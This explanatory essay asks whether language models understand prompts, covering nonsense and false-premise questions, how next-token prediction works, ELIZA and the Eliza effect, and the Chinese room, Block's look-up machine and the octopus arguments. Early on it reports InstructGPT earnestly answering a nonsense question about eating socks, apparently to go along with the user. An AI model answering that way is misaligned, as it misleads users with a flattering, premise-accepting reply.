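# Do Language Models Understand Prompts? Fluent Text, Nonsense Questions and the Eliza Effect

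## What it would mean for a chatbot to understand a prompt

A chatbot is a program that converses in text. Most chatbots today run on a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of writing to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. The prompt is the text a user gives the model. Chatbots answer nearly any prompt in fluent prose, and people disagree about whether this involves any understanding of the prompt. Part of the disagreement concerns questions that have no sensible answer.

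One nonsense question is "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" InstructGPT, which OpenAI made the default model on its paid service in January 2022, replied that there was no clear answer but that many theories might explain the apparent need. It added that no hard scientific evidence supported the theories, and it left the reasons to each person's experience. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, prints this reply beside another model's, which advised against eating socks and recommended fruit and vegetables.

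InstructGPT may have used only the form of the question. Many questions in English prose begin "Why is it important to", cautious remarks about theories and personal experience often follow them, and the program may have produced a text of that type with "socks" in the right slot. Alternatively, it may have drawn on what the words mean, including the fact that socks are not food, but answered as it did because its training had pushed it to go along with whatever a user asks. The reply fits both explanations. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that superficial statistics and a representation of the content can each produce plausible text, and that the text does not reveal which of them produced it.

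A sensible reply is open to the same doubt. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), one model warned that socks are a choking hazard and suggested that the user was "confused about what constitutes a healthy meal or snack after meditating". This reply may show comprehension, but it could also reflect a pattern in ordinary writing, where warnings tend to follow any mention of eating inedible things.

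### From prompt to reply

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words ("meditating" might become "medit" and "ating"). From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. It acquires this ability from a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code, often trillions of tokens long. At each position in that text, a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training maximises as

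L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for the parameters. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that gave the true next token a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69 at that position, and one that gave it 0.001 scores −6.9.

Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the first word of its reply to the socks question. The numbers are invented, and whole words stand in for tokens.

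| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| There | 0.40 |
| It | 0.30 |
| Eating | 0.15 |
| I | 0.10 |
| all other words together | 0.05 |

The program usually draws one word at random in proportion to these numbers, which is called sampling. It adds the word to the text, computes a new table for the next position, and repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. If "It" comes up, "is" might have a probability of 0.8 in the next table, and "not" and "important" might each have 0.5 in the one after that. "It is not" and "It is important" would then each have a probability of 0.30 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12. Whichever appears will shape the rest of the reply, because the model continues from the words it has already produced. A single reply is therefore one of many possible replies, and a careful test samples more than one. Zimmerman and colleagues sampled fifty from each model for each task.

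This loop has no separate step that checks whether the question makes sense. Meaning could still play a part when the model computes its table, because "next-token prediction" describes only the task, not what happens inside a model that performs it well. For example, a program that somehow encodes what rain does to people can more easily predict the word after "He had forgotten his umbrella, so he arrived".

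After this training, the model is a base model, which only continues text. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, gives the standard illustration. The prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences. GPT-3, the base model, continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. InstructGPT gave an explanation, which began with people going to the moon. Fortune (2022) reported that this behavior of GPT-3's made it hard for customers to get the text they wanted.

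GPT-3's list is a reasonable continuation, though it looks like a failure to understand the request. On a web page, a request like this could easily appear at the top of a set of writing exercises. Van Duijn and colleagues borrow from linguistics the distinction between competence (an underlying capacity) and performance (what shows on a particular occasion). A base model that cannot answer in the format a test requires may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different completions.

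Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further, first on example instructions paired with good replies. In a common next step, people compare alternative replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then favours replies that the second model scores highly. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can supply the score. How readily a chatbot pushes back, by replying that a question makes no sense or rests on something false, seems to depend heavily on choices made at these stages. Arena, a platform that compares chatbots, found in 2026 that models clearly pushed back on nonsense questions between 2% and 91% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

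### Three senses of "understand"

Understanding a piece of information often means being able to use it correctly in new cases. Psychologists tell children a story in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while Maxi is out, then ask where Maxi will look for it. A child who follows the story answers "blue". A chatbot that answers "blue" may have kept track of what Maxi believes, or, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, its training text may have contained the test and its answer. Researchers therefore alter the story. If the cupboard doors are transparent, Maxi can see the chocolate, and the right answer becomes "green". Understanding in this sense is a matter of degree, since a chatbot may answer some altered versions correctly and fail on others.

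Understanding can also concern what words are about. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished a name's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses his example of "morning star" and "evening star", which both refer to Venus but differ in sense. A name may also have a sense but no reference, as "Odysseus" perhaps does, though some later philosophers thought this impossible. If understanding requires reference, a chatbot understands "socks" only if the word, as the chatbot uses it, refers to the things people wear on their feet. There is a long debate over whether text alone can establish this link between words and things, known as grounding.

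Understanding can also mean an experience, such as what it is like when a sentence in a half-known language suddenly makes sense. Van Duijn and colleagues treat consciousness as a separate question from understanding language, with much less evidence, and note that researchers generally give little weight to a model's own reports of an inner life. Human writing is full of such reports, so a program that imitates it will produce them whether or not it has any experience.

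A test of correct use, reference or consciousness need not test the others. A student can answer every exam question on the *Odyssey* without settling whether "Odysseus" refers to anybody. A pocket calculator can add numbers it has never been given before, but few people suppose that it feels anything. Zimmerman and colleagues argue that their models used the meaning of instructions, but they expressly do not claim that the models understood as people do. Research on prompts concerns correct use and reference, so most of what follows does too. Consciousness comes up mainly because people attribute it to chatbots.

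### Kinds of defective prompt

A prompt can be defective in several ways that call for different replies. The most obvious defect is scrambled words, as in "The ran this", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*. The words are ordinary English, but they are in no grammatical order, so there is nothing to answer.

A prompt with invented words can be perfectly grammatical. From "How many flurms are in a dask?", a reader can learn only that flurms can be counted and that a dask can contain them. The sensible reply is to ask what the words mean. Real examples often include nouns that do have a meaning. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* includes the question "How many bonks are in a quoit?" A quoit is a ring that players throw at a peg, but nobody measures quoits in bonks.

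A category error uses familiar words but treats a thing as a kind of thing it is not. *RefusalBench* (2025), a set of test questions that a model should decline to answer, gives the example "What color is sadness?" In 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked GPT-3 another such question, about what fried eggs eat for breakfast. These are the clearest nonsense prompts, since they are grammatical but have no sensible answer because their ideas do not fit together.

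Philosophers and linguists have argued for decades over what is wrong with sentences like "The number two is blue". Most linguists seem to hold that they are grammatical but meaningless. The philosopher W. V. Quine dismissed that view as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences", and the opposing view is that such sentences are simply false. Any account has to explain why "John dreamt that the number two is green" is acceptable, while a scrambled string of words remains unacceptable after "John dreamt that". This dispute makes it harder to grade a chatbot's replies to nonsense questions, and so does metaphor. An English speaker asked "What color is sadness?" may well answer "blue" and know exactly what is odd about the question.

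A question with a false premise is still meaningful. "Why did John stop attending?" is a normal question, but if John never attended, it has no true answer and the right response is to correct the premise. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) includes the question "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", with two model replies for graders to compare. One points out that leopards have no wings. The other agrees that leopards are very fast, faster than most birds, which would be a fair attempt at a question about ordinary leopards. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that many bad answers arise because the model answers a different question from the one the user asked. People do this too when they silently repair a slip in someone else's speech, so an answer that ignores a defect may come from either a similar repair or a failure to detect the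 defect.

Finally, a prompt can be meaningful and still have no available answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) distinguishes questions whose answer nobody knows, however detailed the question, from questions that leave out a needed fact, such as "How tall is she?" when "she" is not identified. *BSBench* (Erziev, 2025) contains 40 impossible requests. One is for a program that draws a triangle with sides of 1, 4 and 8, which cannot exist because 1 + 4 is less than 8. Another is to name something that can travel from Earth to the Sun in 2 seconds, when light needs over 8 minutes. A reader has to understand these requests fairly well to see that they are impossible.

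The socks question is somewhere between a category error and a false premise. It resembles a category error because socks are not food, but a determined person could chew and swallow one, so the question has a definite meaning. Its false premise is that doing so matters.

### Word salad and the Eliza effect

Critics sometimes call a chatbot's bad answers "word salad". Merriam-Webster gives the term two senses. In the strict sense, which comes from psychology, it means unintelligible, extremely disorganised speech or writing that is a symptom of a mental disorder. Journalists apply it to politicians in the looser sense of any string of empty or nonsensical words.

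For clinicians, incoherence in the strict sense occurs within a sentence, when the associations between ideas break down. Just, Haegert and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Incoherent Discourse in Non-Affective Psychosis*, quote a patient who said, "I am under tension, I cannot feel joy that you, namely, look stupid". Connecting words such as "namely" and "therefore" throughout the passage give it surface cohesion, but it lacks coherence because the thoughts don't connect. Clinical scales also distinguish incoherence from empty speech. The scale in *Differential structural cortical correlates of positive, negative, and linguistic control formal thought* has separate items for incoherence and poverty of content.

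InstructGPT's reply about socks is not word salad in the strict sense. Its sentences are grammatical, they stay on the subject, and each follows from the one before. A reader can tell what the reply claims and see that it is wrong, which strict word salad doesn't allow. The reply is closer to poverty of content, because it is vague as well as wrong. If the model had named a monastery where monks eat socks, the better word would have been confabulation, which means a fluent and specific answer with no basis in fact. Calling all of these word salad hides the fact that a chatbot's language is usually well formed even when its content is vague or false, which makes chatbots hard to judge.

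The Eliza effect, named after the 1966 chatbot ELIZA, is people's tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than the evidence warrants. It makes conversation alone weak evidence of understanding, because the person judging the program also supplies much of the meaning. Someone who reads that "many theories" explain a practice imagines a speaker with some theories in mind, an assumption that usually works with human writers. Most people also ask chatbots sensible questions, and a program that used only surface patterns might answer these the same way as one that used meaning. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and refuse to see a capacity because it does not take a recognisably human form, which Van Duijn and colleagues call "anthropodenial", a term they take from the primatologist Frans de Waal.

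## ELIZA and the origin of the Eliza effect

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Users typed a sentence on a typewriter linked to a mainframe, and the program typed one back. The replies persuaded some of them that the machine understood what they were saying. ELIZA still comes up in arguments about chatbots, and researchers use it as a baseline in Turing tests. It is a helpful case because Weizenbaum published how it worked in enough detail for other programmers to build copies.

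### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA needed a script, a file of words and rules that Weizenbaum kept separate from the program. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers. Such therapists keep patients talking largely by restating what they say. The largest keyword dictionary tried by 1966 held about 50 words, so ELIZA had no entry for most of what users typed.

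Weizenbaum (1966) explains how ELIZA turns a sentence into a reply. The program scans the sentence from left to right, looking up each word and making fixed substitutions, such as "your" for "my". When it reaches a comma or full stop, it discards everything after the mark if it has already found a keyword, and everything before the mark if it hasn't. Keywords also have ranks, and the program starts with the rules for the highest-ranked one. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" may be keywords. The rules for "I" might give "You say you know everybody laughed at you". But people who talk about "everybody" usually have someone in mind, so Weizenbaum suggests ranking that word higher, which allows the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of".

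The program then looks for a decomposition rule that fits. This is a template that splits a sentence into numbered parts. For the sentence "It seems that you hate me", Weizenbaum uses the template

(0 YOU 0 ME)

in which each 0 stands for any number of words. "It seems that" becomes part 1, "you" part 2, "hate" part 3 and "me" part 4. A reassembly rule attached to the template builds the reply:

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

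The program replaces the 3 with the third part, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The working program swaps pronouns during the scan, so the templates in its script look slightly different. The template (0 YOU 1 ME) also fits this sentence, but it allows exactly one word between "you" and "me", so it would not match "It seems you hate and love me". When one template fails, the program tries the next. It also uses every reassembly rule for a template before repeating any, which keeps the conversation from sounding too mechanical.

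Weizenbaum compares ELIZA's method to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". Wishing to seem sympathetic, the foreigner asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" ELIZA's rule likewise turns "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", "independently of the meaning of BLAH".

The rule doesn't distinguish sensible sentences from senseless ones. It turns "I am married to the square root of Tuesday" into "How long have you been married to the square root of Tuesday?" and "I am flurmish" into "How long have you been flurmish?" It would even turn "I am the ran this" into "How long have you been the ran this?" A therapist might conceivably give the first reply to humour a confused patient, but the rule produces all three in the same way. The apt reply to the unhappy user came from the same rule, so it isn't evidence of comprehension either.

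If a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA usually prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or "I see". A more impressive fallback uses something the user said earlier. In the dialogue that Weizenbaum printed, a woman types early on, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA discards "Well" because a comma follows it, and the keyword "my" triggers two replies, one printed immediately and one stored. Much later she types the single word "Bullies." ELIZA has no rule for this word, so it prints the stored reply, which asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come. A reader sees a therapist connecting the boyfriend with the bullies. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 2.2*, a draft book chapter on the Eliza effect, calls this surprising punchline "nothing but a fallback".

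The script did contain a little knowledge of the world, and Weizenbaum described the whole script as a loose model of some aspects of it. For example, he gave "everybody" a high rank because of an observation about how people talk, which he had made himself before the user typed anything.

### Why Weizenbaum chose a psychiatrist

Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview for ELIZA because it lets one party act as if he knew almost nothing about the world. The program therefore didn't need stored facts about the subjects a patient might raise. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the reply has a purpose. A friend who gave the same reply would seem oddly ignorant, and most other kinds of conversation would have exposed the program within a few lines.

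Weizenbaum thought that users supplied the understanding they saw in ELIZA. People like to feel that someone is listening and understands them, and they protect this impression by crediting the other party with background knowledge, insight and the ability to reason. In a conversation with ELIZA, these were "the speaker's contribution", because users inferred them from replies that the program produced without having them.

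People do this with other people as well. Wardrip-Fruin recounts an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which students asked unseen counsellors yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellors answered at random. The students still interpreted the answers as coherent advice. When two answers contradicted each other, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper plan. This supports Weizenbaum's explanation, because random answers have even less to do with what a person said than ELIZA's replies, which reused the user's words.

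Weizenbaum thought a strange reply might at first raise the user's opinion of ELIZA, because the user would invent a clever reason for it, but that the illusion would fail if the user had to invent too many. He reported that some subjects had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many or how he had tried to convince them.

Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* also proposes that drawing valid conclusions from what a speaker says is a better test of understanding than keeping a conversation going. If a man says he is not married and later mentions his wife, a program that understood him should tentatively infer that he is divorced or widowed, though he may simply be confused. ELIZA could not make such inferences because it discarded every sentence except the few it stored for later use.

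### Users in role, and the secretary

Some of ELIZA's success was due to cooperative users. Weizenbaum's *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) reports that before their first session with DOCTOR, users were told to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, to pretend that they were talking to one, and never to step out of that role. When they did step out of it, the replies deteriorated remarkably quickly.

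Weizenbaum also pointed out that readers who found the printed dialogue natural had supplied the continuity themselves, since every reply except the last responded only to the sentence just before it. A newer version of the program did slightly better, using rules tied to the current topic. In another conversation from the paper, the user types "Maybe" twice. The program treats it as a "no" after a question about whether something is the real reason, and as a "yes" after a question about the psychological cause of a headache.

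The paper also contains the earliest printed version of the best-known story about ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time, and he says she knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it. She typed a few sentences while he watched, then turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He took this as evidence of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding.

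She may have thought ELIZA understood her, or she may simply not have wanted her employer to read what she was typing about her private life. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. Weizenbaum does not record what she thought ELIZA was doing. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*, users' sense of intimacy persisted even after he had explained that the machine understood nothing, which would fit either explanation. The 1967 paper reports no experiment on users and no figures about them, so it does not show which explanation is right.

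### Understanding for a purpose

Much of the 1967 paper is about what it takes for a person or machine to understand a remark. Weizenbaum held that there was "no absolutely reliable test of understanding". To be certain that a person had understood, one would have to perceive everything that person believed, which he thought equivalent to sharing the person's whole life. Yet people understand each other well enough for their purposes. He concluded that machine understanding must also mean understanding "as limited by some objective".

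His examples came from a rewritten ELIZA that could calculate and run several scripts at once. The user told it in English that the area of a sphere is pi times the diameter squared and that a certain ball had a radius of 10, then asked for the ball's area. The program first proposed treating the ball as a circle, which the user rejected. It then proposed a sphere, the user agreed, and it gave 1256.6359, which is correct to two decimal places. Later, when the user stated that a globe was a sphere, the program did the calculation without asking any questions.

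This script relied on about a dozen key phrases. The sentence "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means" happens to contain five of them, but Weizenbaum says the program would answer "I didn't understand you", whereas DOCTOR might have handled it. He considered this an improvement because DOCTOR's replies concealed misunderstandings, and he now wanted programs to reveal them. The reply is an early case of pushback, but it came from a failed match, so the program would have given the same answer to a sensible question about the sea.

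Weizenbaum observed that people feel understood when the other party asks relevant questions and eventually answers theirs or solves their problem. By that standard, he wrote, the programs had "understood what they were being told". This seems generous for a dozen key phrases, but it follows from his definition, which requires anyone who says that a program understands to specify for what purpose. The standard concerns only correct use and leaves open whether "ball", as the program used it, referred to anything round.

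### The verdict of 1976

By 1976 Weizenbaum was much less relaxed. He told the story of the secretary again in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) quotes both versions, and the facts in them are nearly the same. But Weizenbaum, who in 1967 had used the story to illustrate how well a program could maintain an illusion, now used it to show how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with a computer. He wrote that very short exposure to a fairly simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

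Other reactions had shocked him too. The University of St Andrews lecture notes *Joseph Weizenbaum* mention therapists who proposed automated therapy and people who believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding natural language. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a network of computer therapists in something like large telephone booths. In a 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston quote, Weizenbaum called most of the psychiatrists who took an interest "instant converts" and said many of those around Cambridge kept urging him to develop ELIZA for psychiatric use.

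"Delusional" is a stronger word than these cases support. The secretary knew that she was using a machine. A psychiatrist who wanted to give ELIZA to patients may have thought that talking helps people even when nobody is listening, a belief that could be medically wrong without being a delusion about the program. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that the illusion comes from normal interpretation rather than an abnormal error. People constantly assign meaning to what they read, and they usually correct their mistakes easily. On this view, ELIZA's users read its output as they would any other text, although there was no thought behind it. This explains the secretary's behavior at least as well as delusion does, and it also fits Garfinkel's students.

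### The recovered program

Shrager's main argument is that Weizenbaum never meant to build a chatbot. The title of the 1966 paper describes ELIZA as a program "For the Study of" communication between people and machines, and the paper suggests experiments, such as measuring how long a script could keep users believing that a person was answering, or making the program gradually worse to see when they stopped believing it. An unpublished outline in MIT's archives starts from the observation that people can feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said. If Shrager is right, ELIZA was a research tool for studying interpretation, and DOCTOR was a demonstration that became too popular.

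The case is good but not conclusive. Weizenbaum never carried out the experiments, and the writer Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed him, described ELIZA as an attempt to simulate or caricature a therapist. A group at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School did use ELIZA to study two-party conversations. They complained that its plausible replies often led to "disputes over the alleged intelligence of the computer", which distracted people from the research.

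Shrager is less convincing about language models. He likens them to ELIZA, saying that they get lost when a conversation changes direction or refers back to something earlier. ELIZA had that trouble because it discarded its input. A language model has the earlier conversation in its context, and current chatbots routinely refer back to it.

For about 50 years hardly anyone could check what the original program did. In 2021 Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the code among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane, Hay and colleagues (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025) typed in most of its some 2,600 lines by hand, wrote several missing functions and tracked down a fatal error of a single character. In December 2024 the program ran again, on software that imitates the original mainframe. The recovered version lacks some features of the published one, including the stack of ranked keywords.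 Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) count at least five major versions between 1965 and 1968 or later, and list scripts for purposes including teaching mathematics and parodying Richard Nixon.

Most people who have tried ELIZA have used a copy. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at BBN, wrote one in Lisp from the published description, and it spread among universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a magazine printed a short BASIC version by Shrager, which hobbyists could type into the first mass-market home computers. ELIZAGEN's *The Genealogy of ELIZA* compares 27 versions by design. Those in BASIC, Python and JavaScript typically dropped the memory and the ranking of keywords. Someone who knew ELIZA only from one of these would never have seen anything like the "Bullies" reply, and might reasonably wonder why the program attracted so much attention.

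Hand-edited records indicate that Weizenbaum tidied the famous dialogue before publication, and he probably drew on several conversations. Berry and Ciston found a version dated 22 March 1965 in which the woman hopes to get along with her father and never mentions her mother. Later writers have tended to treat the woman in the dialogue and the secretary as the same person, though nothing shows that they were. Berry and Ciston wondered at first whether either woman was real, but by August 2024 they were fairly certain that they knew the secretary's name.

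### How the effect got its name

The origin of the term "Eliza effect" is unclear. Weizenbaum sometimes gets the credit, but the term does not occur in his 1967 paper. People were using it in online forums by 1991, and computer scientists had probably used it for much longer. The Jargon File's *eliza effect* (1997), an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang, gives an early written definition that differs from the usual one. It applies the term to people's habit of attaching associations from past experience to symbols. For example, programmers expect "+" to mean addition, though nothing about the sign itself makes it suitable for that. The entry calls this habit a good thing in a programming language, but warns that it can blind people to serious shortcomings in an AI system.

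The sociologist Sherry Turkle defined the Eliza effect broadly in her book *Life on the Screen*, as the tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are. She argued that even a little interactivity leads people to project their own complexity onto a machine. Her definition also covers programs that don't use language, so it would include a player who credits a simple chess program with cunning.

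The usual sense of the term follows Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995) that people "read far more understanding than is warranted" into what computers print. Much later, he directed similar suspicions at language models. Everyone can agree on how much understanding is warranted for ELIZA, since its rules can be read, but how much is warranted for a language model is disputed. A critic who dismisses someone's belief in a chatbot's understanding as the Eliza effect therefore assumes the answer to that dispute.

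Hofstadter's simplest example of the Eliza effect is a customer who believes that a cash machine is grateful for a deposit because its screen displays "THANK YOU". Almost nobody would believe this, because a machine can obviously display a fixed phrase without feeling grateful. But Hofstadter thought that people became confused very quickly once a machine's behaviour was only a little more complicated, and that even experts could make this mistake.

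Hofstadter's main targets were claims that programs could draw deep analogies. Moson's *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers* collects passages making this complaint from Hofstadter's preface of the same name. One claim was that a program had made an analogy between heat flow and water flow. Hofstadter replied that the program would first have to know that water is wet, that it takes the shape of its container, that wood floats on it, and so on indefinitely. In his view, it had only matched two sparse data structures, some of whose strings were spelled like the English words "heat" and "water". If a programmer had consistently replaced "water" with "flurm", readers would have been less inclined to picture real water, but such a program could have found the same match, just as ELIZA's rule would accept any BLAH.

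Hofstadter had a stake in this, because his own group worked on analogies between short strings of letters, such as abc and xyz, and he worried that publicity for grander claims made that work look microscopic. His objection is still fair, but he asks for an endless list of facts about water and never says how much of the list would be enough. People manage with partial knowledge of most things they talk about. Under his 1967 approach, Weizenbaum would have asked what the analogy was for, and then whether the program knew enough for that purpose.

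### How much the stories prove

In another popular story, a company vice president typed a message to someone he thought was a colleague, asking whether he could use the computer that morning. ELIZA answered "Why do you ask" and kept responding in the same way until he declared the exchange ridiculous. Wardrip-Fruin, who repeats the story from a 1997 book by Janet Murray, notes that many apocryphal versions circulate, including one with Weizenbaum in it. If it happened, the vice president mistook a program for a person, which was easy to do because he expected a person, whereas the secretary knew she was talking to a program. Writers often tell the two stories together, but a user could mistake a program for a person without feeling understood by it, or feel understood while knowing it is a program.

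A few believable cases show that some people read too much into ELIZA, but not how many did so, how strongly, or for how long, because people are more likely to repeat striking stories than accounts of users who quickly saw the trick. Weizenbaum had already described a suitable measure in a 1962 article about a game-playing program, which Shrager quotes. He suggested, somewhat sarcastically, scoring an "artificially intelligent" program by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the length of time they stayed fooled. A program that fooled 60% of its users for five minutes would then score the same as one that fooled 10% for half an hour. Neither of his papers on ELIZA gives either figure.

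## Philosophical arguments about meaning from text alone

People can read ELIZA's rules and see that they work the same way whatever the user's words mean, but they can't check a language model like that because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no programmer chose. Some philosophers and linguists think the check is unnecessary. They argue that a language model cannot understand a prompt, either because it is only a computer program or because it learned only from text. If they are right, a good answer to any question, including a nonsense one, is no evidence of understanding.

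The two objections are separate. A robot that learned the word "sock" by handling socks would have learned from more than text, but it would still be running a program.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle (1980) examined a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate it will answer no, although the story never says so. Schank's program could do the same using stored facts about restaurants. Searle denied that the program understood anything, even though it drew the kind of inference that Weizenbaum had proposed as a better test than conversation.

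Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and identify them only by shape. Without his knowing it, the symbols that come in are stories and questions, and the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word. His argument is roughly this:

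- A person who knows no Chinese could follow any program for answering questions in Chinese and still not understand Chinese.
- If running the right program were enough for understanding, that person would understand Chinese.
- So running a program is not enough for understanding.

A language model has no rulebook like Schank's, but a person could in principle do its arithmetic on paper. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and needs very roughly 350 billion additions and multiplications for each token. At one per second, the man in the room would take about 11,000 years to produce one token. A reader who pictures a man leafing through a book is not picturing anything like this process, and may have less reason to trust an intuition about it, though Searle would presumably answer that speed is irrelevant.

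A common objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules, notes and stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He added that if processing information were enough for the system to understand, a stomach might have to count as understanding too.

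Memorising the rules does not settle whether the system understands. Suppose someone who has never heard of chess carries out a chess program in his head, as long strings of ones and zeros. He might trap an opponent's queen without knowing that there was a queen. He would not recognise the program's ability to play chess as his own, so his ignorance is a poor guide to what the program can do. The systems reply therefore blocks Searle's argument, at least for understanding in the sense of correct use. But the reply gives no positive reason to think that the system understands, and Searle was right that its supporters can't simply cite the system's good answers again.

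Other critics offered the robot reply, which is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle thought these critics had already conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and others move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. His answer has the same weakness, since it again treats the man's ignorance as the system's. The robot reply does connect the symbols with things, which is what people who worry about reference want.

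Searle thought that some machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. He held that brains produce understanding through their causal powers, and that other materials might have such powers too. But he did not identify these powers, so nobody can examine a computer to see whether it has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his wider target as functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles and not by the material that plays them. A convinced functionalist will therefore reject his interpretation of the Chinese room from the start.

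### A machine that looks up its replies

A different argument concerns what behaviour can prove. The mathematician Alan Turing had suggested that a machine can be said to think if a judge can't tell it from a person in typed conversation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block strengthened this test so that the result didn't depend on how gullible the judge was. In his version, a system has conversational intelligence if it can answer sensibly whatever anyone types. Block then described a machine that meets this standard but is plainly unintelligent.

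In Block's thought experiment, a huge team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type within an hour and in which one party always makes sense. To keep that party consistent, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a user types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The user types C, and the machine searches for conversations that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine never gives a foolish reply, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

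Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. We already reason this way about people. In another of his examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, until we learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other. Block did not require a machine to work like a human, and he would have accepted Martians whose minds were organised quite differently. He required only that the intelligence not all be someone else's. He admitted that he couldn't say much about what richer kind of processing was needed.

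*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, rather than its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence. It is hard to identify behaviour that would show this. The machine would not know about events after its programmers finished, but Block pointed out that an intelligent castaway would not know about them either, and the machine's list of conversations already includes some in which the user tells it the news. Block's argument seems to succeed for conversations of limited length.

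Block's argument doesn't show that language models are look-up tables. A user choosing from only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 50 turns could produce 10¹⁵⁰ different sequences. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a training collection of ten trillion (10¹³) tokens is far smaller still. A chatbot that answers new questions must therefore use something far more compact than a list. But ELIZA's rule for "I am BLAH" was also compact and worked for endless new sentences, so a model that isn't a look-up table could still be closer to ELIZA than to a person who understands.

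### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, moved the argument from programs to training data. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both linguists who work on computers and language, began with definitions. Form is any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. M contains each pair (e, i) in which someone can use expression e to convey intent i. To understand is to work out i from e. When someone calls "Open the window!", e is the words, and i involves an actual window that the speaker wants open. They also define a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs expressions with standing meanings, the part that stays constant from one use to the next. C too must connect language with something outside it, for example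 by allowing people to test a sentence for truth.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very clever octopus, O, taps the undersea cable. O has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, O doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in similar exchanges. A may accept this, but only because A interprets it as meaningful. Then a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and begs for advice, and O can't give any useful help.

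The reasoning behind the story is simple:

- Meaning is a relation between language and something outside language.
- A text collection contains the language and not the other side of the relation.
- Nobody can learn a relation from data that show only one side of it.
- So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

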